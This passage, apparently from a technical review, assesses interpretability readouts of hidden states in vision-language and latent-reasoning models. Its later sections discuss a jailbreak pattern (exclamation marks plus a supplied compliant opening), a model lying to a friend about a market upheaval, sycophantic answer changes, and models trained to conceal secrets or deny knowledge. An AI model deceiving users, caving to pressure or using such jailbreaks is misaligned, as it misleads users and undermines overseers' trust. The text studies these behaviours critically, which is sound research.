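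### Where the information about an object sits

For names in text, researchers usually read the last token. An image has no equivalent position, so Neo and colleagues tested which image tokens the model needs to identify an object. They replaced selected tokens with an average vector, calculated from 50,000 other images, and counted how often the model then failed to identify an object it had identified before. In three tests, they asked the model to describe the image, to answer a yes-or-no question about the object, and to answer an open question such as "What is on the bed?" The table shows the percentage of correct identifications that LLaVA 1.5 lost.

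| Replaced tokens | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches showing the object | 12.6 | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| The same patches and their neighbours | 33.4 | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| Tokens with the most influence on the answer, by a gradient method | 40 | 49 | 36 | 50 |
| Unusually long tokens | 3.1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Information about an object is thus concentrated around its location in the picture, but it also spreads to patches outside the object, presumably because attention in the encoder mixes neighbouring patches. A readout from a single patch may therefore miss part of it.

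The exact percentages deserve less weight, because the LLaVA 1.5 figures on the first two tests seem to come from about 40 images. Neo and colleagues selected 4,318 images, but those figures all match fractions of 39 or 41. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern on what looks like a larger sample. It lost between 83% and 96% of its correct answers when they replaced the object's patches and the neighbouring ones.

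### Reading image tokens with the logit lens

Neo and colleagues then applied the logit lens to every image token at every layer. They had not expected it to work well, since LLaVA was not trained to predict a next token at image positions. On 170 photographs with fairly large objects, the top token named the object's class for an average of 23.7% of the object's patches. This was measured at the best layer for each image, on average layer 25.7 of 33. On Qwen2-VL 2B the figure was 6.5%, again in the late layers.

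Choosing the best layer for each image raises these scores, but requiring one exact word lowers them. For example, the lens gave "diam" and "cross" for a patterned sweater, which seem to describe the diamond pattern and are more specific than the name of the garment.

The lens also produced words that seem to come from the language model. In a photograph of apples, some background patches gave numbers, perhaps a count of the apples. When Neo and colleagues replaced those tokens, the model's description didn't change and the numbers still appeared in the lens. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) points out more generally that the unembedding matrix can't show whether the encoder and adapter supplied a meaning or the language model's layers added it. It proposes comparing image tokens with the model's input embeddings instead. If researchers do this directly after the adapter, the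 language model's layers can't have added any meaning because none of them has run yet.

Since the lens decodes a state as a prediction, it can also give the word that would come next. In one image containing printed text, Krojer and colleagues found that the lens decoded the image patch for "couch" as "potato".

Other work tries to improve on the logit lens or apply it. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) takes attention heads that read printed text in images and combines their weights into one matrix. In four models, this matrix decoded ordinary image tokens better than the logit lens did. The directions it reads from also affect how the models describe images. In Patchscopes terms, the matrix resembles a mapping function that comes from the model's own weights and needs no training. At each step of text generation, *Revisit What You See* (2025) decodes the image tokens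 over a short list of candidate words, finds the image token whose distribution is closest to the model's own prediction, and combines that distribution with the prediction.

### Matching image tokens to text in context

Krojer and colleagues argue that an image token should be compared with words in sentences, because a word's embedding and its row in the unembedding matrix both lack context. They ran each language model on about 3 million short image descriptions and stored the hidden states at eight layers for up to 20 occurrences of each vocabulary token. Their method, LatentLens, compares an image token's state with the stored states from all eight layers and returns the sentences that contain the closest matches by cosine similarity. This avoids fluent but false generated answers, because the model generates no text, but the method can return only sentences from the collection.

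GPT-5 scored each method by looking at an image patch, its surroundings and the method's five best words, and deciding whether at least one word was related. On average over 15 models and all layers, LatentLens gave a related word for 68% of image tokens. Direct comparison with the input embeddings gave 32%, and the logit lens 24%. For four of the models, the evaluation also included a tuned lens trained on image tokens, with these results in percent.

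| Image encoder | Language model | LatentLens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | OLMo 7B | 72.3 | 34.3 | 25.2 |
| SigLIP | Qwen2 7B | 74.3 | 10.8 | 7.4 |
| DINOv2 | Llama 3 8B | 77.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| SigLIP | Llama 3 8B | 62.3 | 7.1 | 8.9 |

The tuned lens helped on one model and hurt on the other three. It is trained to match the model's final prediction, which is a poor guide to an image patch's content if the model doesn't need to predict anything useful at that position.

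The test is lenient, because GPT-5 could also accept words for related ideas or for things elsewhere in the picture. About two thirds of the accepted readings named something visible in the patch. Leniency can't explain the whole result, though, since only about 12% of tokens passed when an adapter had trained for 100 steps. GPT-5 agreed with human judges in 84.4% of cases. A stricter control would show the judge the words for a patch from a different photograph, because the stored sentences all describe pictures, and words such as "white" or "man" fit many pictures.

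How closely image tokens resemble words depends on how developers train the adapter. When Krojer and colleagues trained one only to answer "top" or "bottom" to questions about an object's position, the share of interpretable tokens fell from 72% to 38%. Among existing models, the share ranged from 33–35% for Qwen2.5-VL 32B and LLaVA-NeXT 34B to 86% for Molmo 7B, so a text prompt may decode some models' image tokens much better than others'.

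Their results also bear on the choice of target layer. Image tokens entering the language model were most similar to text states from its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. From the middle of the network onward, image tokens in most models were closest to text states from the same depth. An image state taken at the language model's input may therefore work best in a middle layer of the inspection prompt, much later than the same-layer rule or SelfIE's fixed layer 3 would put it.

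### One patch, worked through

In one example from OLMo 7B with CLIP, the patch seems to show part of a building. CLIP computes a vector for the patch, the adapter converts it, and the language model updates it through 16 layers. Krojer and colleagues save the resulting state and compare it with stored states from text. The closest is the state of the word "building" in "a white and black peaked building with a peaked roof", with a cosine similarity of 0.415.

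They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the words before "building", kept the versions whose states were closest to the image token, and repeated this for six rounds. The best result was "grand arched beige building", with a similarity of 0.463. Both readouts describe a building, but its colour and shape differ between them. The matched word seems more reliable than the words around it, although in a check of 50 accepted readouts, the researchers judged the surrounding words helpful in 64% of cases and misleading in 8%.

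To decode the same state by patching, one would scale it down to the usual length of a text state and insert it at layer 16 of the description prompt, in place of "x". The model could then describe the image patch in its own words, without being limited to the stored sentences. It could also add arches and columns that the image patch doesn't show, because buildings often have them. Inserting the state of an image patch from another photograph would show how much of the description depended on the original state.

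### Questions, facts and the text around an image

An image token's state can contain information from the text as well as the image. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) placed a task before the picture and trained probes on each object's image tokens to predict whether the task referred to that object. Accuracy started near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. With no text, or with text that didn't state the task, it stayed at chance in every layer. So a readout from an image token may reflect the question as well as the picture, but only if the question comes first. LLaVA puts the image first, so its image tokens can't attend to the question.

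Information about the image also moves into the text. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) corrupted the image and patched in the text tokens' states from a run with the original image. The model could recover the right answer from these states alone, although they seem to be a secondary source of information in normal runs. This causal test didn't decode the states into words. LLaVA also draws directly on the image patches. Its performance fell to 67% of the normal level when Neo and colleagues stopped its last token from attending to the object's patches and their neighbours.

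Facts about a pictured person or place may be harder to extract than facts about a named one. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that LLaVA-style models recall facts less accurately from images than their language models do from text. Patching in the early MLP outputs that the language model uses for recall closed 35% of this gap. Back-patching, which returns a later state to an earlier layer, closed 13%, less than the 16% that random patches closed. The paper suggests that the model identifies the subject too late for the layers that normally retrieve facts about it. If so, patching an early image state into a prompt such as "The capital of X is" could fail because the state doesn't yet identify the country.

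### Audio

There is less evidence for sound. Neo and colleagues cite parallel work by Wu, Yu and colleagues, who found similar logit-lens patterns for images and audio. Krojer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ògúnrèmí and others that compared speech states with the input embeddings. Both approaches decode audio states only into single vocabulary items. The experiment that moved states eight layers down in audio-language models used patching only as a causal test. None of the three shows whether a model could describe a sound from one inserted state.

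### Models that reason without words

Some models replace part of their written reasoning with vectors, often called latent thoughts. In Coconut, as *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains, the model takes its final hidden state at one step and feeds it back as the input to the next, instead of choosing a token. CODI trains a model to reason with such vectors by matching its hidden states to those of a version that writes its steps out. If $p_k$ is the position of the $k$th latent thought, then

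$$z_k = h_{p_k-1}^{L}.$$

A model that reasons with latent thoughts in effect patches its own last-layer state into the input of the next position. Training has taught its early layers to process such vectors, so latent thoughts might suit an inspection prompt better than most hidden states. The main results so far come from simpler tools than inspection prompts.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained CODI on arithmetic problems where every intermediate value is known. With inputs 4, 9 and 6, the model has to calculate $4 \times 9 + 1 = 37$ and then $37 \times 6 + 1 = 223$, keeping only the remainder after division by 50, so the answer is 23. The model has six latent thoughts and three layers. Using the logit lens, they could read the intermediate value (37 in this example) at all six positions, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, so they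 decoded each latent thought into text, but only into a single number.

They used patching only to test which positions matter. After changing the second input, they restored the states from the original run one position at a time. Accuracy returned to 100% when they patched the marker before the first thought, to about 80% for the first thought, and to about 70% for the second. Patching any later thought had no effect, although the value was readable there. The later thoughts may still contribute, because when one was patched, the answer position could also attend to earlier thoughts that held the wrong value. In a separate test, the answer position could attend to only one latent thought, and any of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy.

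With four or more calculations in a row, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. With prime divisors, accuracy dropped and the readable values weakened or disappeared. These results come from tiny models on one kind of task, so it isn't clear that latent thoughts in larger models are as easy to read.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, tested models of up to 8 billion parameters. They averaged each block of latent vectors that should correspond to a written reasoning step, then applied the model's final output step to the average. The top token was correct 38% of the time. They also trained a linear map that made the latent vectors much more similar to the states from written reasoning. They conclude that the vectors are faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning.

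Chang and colleagues' causal tests give this conclusion little support. Removing all the latent thoughts changed only 10.7% of the answers, so most answers didn't depend on them. Moving an entire sequence of latent thoughts from one problem to another changed 2.5% of the answers, compared with 95% for written reasoning. They describe this as effective transfer of a plan because the result shifted towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, against 30.0% for written text. If that figure counts how often the answer's probability moved in the right direction, it is no better than chance.

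*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) also intervened on latent thoughts without decoding them. It perturbed Coconut's vectors and the tokens of written reasoning separately to compare how much each affects the output.

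## What have readouts shown about harmful requests, jailbreaks and moral choices?

A chat model's reply often omits what led to it, as when the model refuses a request or answers a moral question in one word. Chen and colleagues used SelfIE to investigate such replies in Llama 2 70B Chat. Most of their case studies consist of a few readouts that they selected from a single prompt. For example, the trolley question below has over 70 tokens, which gives more than 5,600 hidden states across the model's 80 layers, and they published readouts from three of them. The cases are illustrations rather than measurements, and each has at least one rival explanation.

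### Harmful knowledge behind a refusal

Chen and colleagues asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail, and it refused. They then inserted the hidden states of tokens in the weapon's name into an inspection prompt whose reply began "Sure, the materials mentioned in the message are:". The readouts from layers 15 and 20 listed the usual components. The readout from layer 75 was similar but named the wrong liquid. Such lists appeared at many tokens and layers, and Chen and colleagues infer that safety training hides harmful answers only on the surface and leaves the knowledge in the model.

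The question doesn't mention any materials, so the state may only have identified the weapon, and later layers may have supplied the list, as they could with Curie's Nobel Prizes. The inspection prompt also asks for a list, and the model seems to produce one whatever state is patched in. For example, patching in the layer-15 state of "build" from the same question produced glue, wood and a screwdriver.

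The readouts are therefore good evidence that the model has learned what a Molotov cocktail is, but not that it retrieved the list while refusing. Patching in the hidden state for "Molotov cocktail" from a harmless text, such as a history of the Second World War, would show whether the harmful request affected the readout.

### Urgency in an adversarial prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained model answer a request it would normally refuse. Chen and colleagues used a known type that adds a run of exclamation marks to the request and supplies the opening of a compliant reply, and the model complied. At one of the exclamation marks, the layer-45 readout described a sense of urgency. Two readouts from layer 79 contained a description of a user who wants help in a crisis and a request that the user stop writing in capitals.

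They infer that the model detects urgency in its early layers, concludes in its late layers that the user is in crisis, and complies to avoid the user's aggression. But layer 45 is past the middle of the network, and none of the published readouts mentions aggression or a reason for complying.

A simpler explanation is that the readouts describe punctuation. SelfIE inserts the state five times, and a message of five exclamation marks would sound urgent in any context. The prompt had no words in capitals, so the model probably made up the complaint about them. The compliant opening might have been enough on its own to make the model answer. Removing the exclamation marks and keeping the opening would test this, but the case study doesn't include that test.

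### A moral choice

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. When Chen and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, the model answered that it would pull the lever. When they also asked for a reason, it answered that it wouldn't, because that would be an active decision to divert the trolley. That reason can't explain the one-word answer, so they examined the hidden states from the one-word version.

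The layer-75 readout at the question mark after "lever" was that many people would answer "yes" without hesitation. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model's answer might come from conforming to majority opinion. Two layer-76 readouts at the end of the prompt suggest a different reason. One described sacrificing one person to save others, and the other was the maxim that the needs of the many outweigh the needs of the few.

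A bigger problem is that the question mark comes before the instruction to answer in one word, so its state can't reflect that instruction. If the two prompts are identical up to that point, as they appear to be, the state at the question mark is the same in both runs and can't explain why the model said "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The remark about majority opinion is also common in discussions of the trolley problem, so the model could represent it without basing its answer on it.

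### Deception and giving way to the user

In another scenario, the model knows of a coming market upheaval, and revealing it could cause panic. A friend asks whether it expects any major changes, and the model answers "No." The layer-38 readout at "cause" was about keeping quiet to avoid a panic. The layer-69 readout at "What", in the final question, was that lying to protect oneself or others from harm is justifiable. The first readout can't be a decision to deceive the friend, because the friend appears only later in the prompt. It is more likely a guess at how the text continues.

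Chen and colleagues also collected 100 scenarios in which the model chose to deceive. For each of seven themes, including "User is in distress", "Weighing benefits" and "It is acceptable to lie", they took the 100 readouts most similar to the theme and plotted which layers these came from. They report a clear progression of reasoning from lower to higher layers.

But a search for the 100 closest readouts always finds 100, however poorly they match. A comparison with scenarios in which the model told the truth would show whether the pattern is related to deception. States from different depths also tend to produce different kinds of readout, which could create a progression by itself.

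Another example concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. The model correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then changed its answer to India when the user objected. The layer-55 readout at the end of the first question stated that China was the largest producer. The readout from the same layer at the end of the objection stated that the user was right and it wasn't. These readouts are consistent with the objection changing what the model represents. However, the model also prepares its reply at the last token before it, and this reply began with an apology, so the second readout may only paraphrase the coming text.

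How far to trust any single readout depends on how often untrained readouts are right. AE Studio repeated its topic test on four Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, counting a readout as correct if the right topic was among its 100 closest matches out of about 50,000. The untrained method succeeded less than 2% of the time at every size. With a trained mapping, the success rate was 74% on the smallest model and 85% on the largest. These rates may not carry over to SelfIE, which uses a different kind of vector and a different insertion point, but they suggest that using a large model isn't enough to make untrained readouts reliable.

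### Erasing a harmful answer

If readouts identify something that affects the model's behaviour, changing the hidden states they flag should change that behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested this by editing the weights of a single layer.

To make the model safer, they used only the plain Molotov question, without any adversarial text, and read the states after layer 15. Llama itself judged each readout. The reward $R$ was $-1$ if the readout contained harmful objects and $+1$ otherwise. If $h$ is the state and $c$ is a copy of it that training treats as a constant, the loss is

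$$\mathcal{L} = -R\,\frac{h \cdot c}{\lVert c\rVert^2}.$$

The gradient with respect to $h$ is $-Rc/\lVert c\rVert^2$, so a training step with $R=-1$ moves the state opposite to its own direction. For example, if $c=(3,4)$ and the step size is 5, the state moves to $(2.4, 3.2)$ and its length falls from 5 to 4. A step with $R=+1$ makes the state longer. In practice, the step changes the layer's weights, so its effect on the state is less direct.

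They made eight such updates, each taking 30 seconds. They then tested the model on 388 harmful requests, with and without one adversarial prompt, and on 844 facts that the original model knew.

| Measure (%) | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, with the adversarial prompt | 89.06 | 4.4 |
| Harmful answers, without it | 1.84 | 1.79 |
| Known facts answered correctly | 100 | 95.85 |

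This is a large effect for an edit based on one question, with a loss of only about 35 of the 844 facts. The edit also generalised well across subjects, since the requests covered topics as different as credit card fraud and sabotaging a competitor.

That generalisation is evidence against the claim that the edit erased harmful knowledge. The training did not target what the model knows about credit card fraud, so the edit more likely made the model readier to refuse. Readouts after the edit mostly no longer listed the weapon's materials, but the training reward depended on those readouts, so it directly favoured this result. Chen and colleagues also tested only one adversarial prompt, and the facts test can't show whether the model now refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

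The edit is weak evidence that the readouts are accurate. Each one affected training only through a judgement of harmful or not harmful, so most of its wording could have been wrong without changing the outcome. Rewarding the same states at random would test whether even that judgement mattered. Chen and colleagues report a random comparison for their edit of a moral preference, but not for this one. The result therefore shows that a small change to layer 15 can strongly affect refusals, but not that the readouts were needed to find that change.

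### Overriding a moral preference

For the second edit, Chen and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios about humans and aliens, each with an instruction to consider humans more important. One scenario is about whose environmental policies an interstellar summit should focus on. They used one scenario to make the edit and the other 100 to test it.

This time they trained layer 6 to output a chosen vector, the layer-50 state of "equal" in a sentence about treating aliens and humans as equals. The readout of that state was about recognising the worth of all individuals. The training minimised the squared distance between this vector and layer 6's output at "than" in the instruction to hold humans "more important than" aliens. It took two updates and 20 seconds. For comparison, they made the same kind of edit with a randomly chosen state and target.

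| Answers to 100 new scenarios (%) | Humans first | Equal weight | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| After the readout-guided edit | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| After a random edit | 95 | 1 | 4 |

The random edit shows that not every disturbance of this kind turns the answers towards equality. The chosen target clearly carried something relevant, and its readout was about the right subject. But the sentence it came from states the idea outright, so a researcher could have picked the same target without a readout. A stricter test would compare states from that sentence whose readouts mention equality with states whose readouts don't.

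Chen and colleagues argue that the model didn't just memorise an answer, because its explanations fit each new scenario. However, the edited model answered "Equal" even though the questions offered only "Human" or "Alien", including when asked who should headline a music festival. The edit seems to have pushed the model strongly towards one idea, and once it has written "Equal", it can easily add a suitable justification.

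They also edited layer 3 so that the model would treat a Molotov cocktail as a drink. Afterwards, it defined a Molotov cocktail as a mix of vodka, triple sec and citrus juice, and when told that someone was in hospital because of one, it suggested alcohol poisoning. The edit may have replaced the concept, as they claim. But they applied it at "ot", a piece of "Molotov", so it may instead have stopped the model from combining the pieces of the name, so that it relied on the word "cocktail" for the meaning.

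### Editing facts

Chen and colleagues ran the most systematic test of readout-guided editing, using 844 facts. They changed the first two layers whose readouts gave the original answer, using a state whose readout gave a new answer as the target. The content of the readouts mattered more than in the safety edit because they were used to choose both the layers and the target.

The edited model gave the new answer to 58.40% of the original prompts and 36.12% of paraphrases, and 90.43% of its answers to unrelated prompts were still correct. For ROME, an established editing method, the figures were 50.95%, 33.29% and 94.94%. The reported harmonic means, 59.77% and 56.92%, don't match these figures, which give about 53.7% and 49.8%, but ROME scores lower either way. ROME was also at a disadvantage because the hardware limited it to the last five layers.

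A 58% success rate suggests that the readouts were often informative enough to guide an edit. Estimating how much they contributed would require repeating the edits at layers or with targets whose readouts were wrong.

### How a model describes its user

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, used readouts to study why a model refuses some users and not others. They had another model rewrite harmful requests to sound less suspicious, and tested Llama 2 13B Chat on 100 of them. Llama began to answer, or showed willingness to, in 39% of cases. They then applied steering vectors at layer 13, each representing a type of user. Subtracting the vector for a selfish user raised the rate to 52%, while subtracting a vector for refusal raised it to only about 42%.

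To find out what the steering changed, they inserted steered states into SelfIE-style prompts. After they subtracted the selfish vector, readouts about the user's motives were charitable. For a request for misinformation, the readout described a fictional study meant to make readers think critically. They also measured how strongly the inspection prompt led to "good" rather than "bad" as a description of the motives:

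$$s = \frac{p_{\text{good}} - p_{\text{bad}}}{p_{\text{good}} + p_{\text{bad}}}.$$

The score is the value of $s$ with steering minus its value without steering. If "good" and "bad" each have probability 0.1 without steering, and steering raises "good" to 0.3 but leaves "bad" at 0.1, the score is 0.5. Subtracting the selfish vector gave higher scores than adding it.

This design is stronger than a single case study because the request and the inspection prompt stay the same while the steering changes. But the vector was added and the state was read at the same layer, layer 13, so the inserted state contains the vector itself. The readout might describe the added selfishness, or its removal, without showing how the model would otherwise have judged the request. It also can't show that a kinder view of the user caused the model to answer.

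In the same study, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested whether earlier layers contain harmful content when the final output is a refusal. They chose the first word of the reply by applying the logit lens to the prompt's last token at an earlier layer, then let the model continue normally. At the best single layer, 25, the model responded to 40% of requests, about the same as with plain prompting. The rate was 55% when a request counted as answered if any layer above 13 worked.

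The paper concludes that harmful information is often still present in earlier layers, and that decoding can recover it most of the time. Without steering, however, the success rate was 55%. If that includes the 39% of requests that the model answers anyway, the method succeeded on about a quarter of the refused requests, with 13 attempts at each. The experiment also decodes only one word from the hidden state. If that word isn't the start of an apology, the model may go on to comply, and the harmful content then comes from the later generation.

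*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), a study of three chat models, argues that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. This distinction may matter for all these experiments. If the paper is right, an edit could change a model's refusals without changing whether it represents the request as harmful, and a readout that mentions danger need not reflect a decision to refuse.

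### Tests with known secrets

Researchers can check readouts of concealed knowledge much better when they choose the secret themselves. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without using it. They recovered the word with the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, and also with methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs.

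A larger study from the same year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also tested models that secretly follow an encoded instruction and models that know the user's gender but deny it. A smaller language model acted as an auditor and had to guess the secret from one method's output. Narrow training can leave unusually strong traces in the hidden states and make internal methods look better than they are, so the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data for the two models with small training sets.

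The logit lens and sparse autoencoders consistently improved the auditor's guesses, but the best results in every setting came from methods that write the opening of the model's reply so that the most natural continuation reveals the secret. The comparison doesn't include decoding by patching, but it is relevant to the Molotov readouts because SelfIE also writes the opening of the reply. Running the same opening on the ordinary name, with no patch, would show how much of the disclosure comes from the opening.

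*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) instructed eight models to conceal answers they knew and looked for signs of recognition in their hidden states. Its method, which isn't a patching readout, identified the concealed answer at rates of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for items the models didn't know. The study also tested models that had been trained or modified to withhold knowledge. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing concealed knowledge from ignorance.

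| Model | Hidden states | Text only | Model's outputs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, trained to conceal | 0.718 | 0.517 | 0.645 | – |
| Password-locked | 0.892 | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.848 | 0.621 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

The hidden states added information in the two cases with a combined score, although the outputs alone did slightly better than the states on the circuit-broken model. The study also found that a probe can seem to decode a concealed belief when it is only detecting the answer the model is about to give. A simple probe scored 0.985 this way but fell to chance when the researchers separated the model's belief from its output, while the recognition method still worked. SelfIE's readouts from the end of a prompt could have the same weakness.
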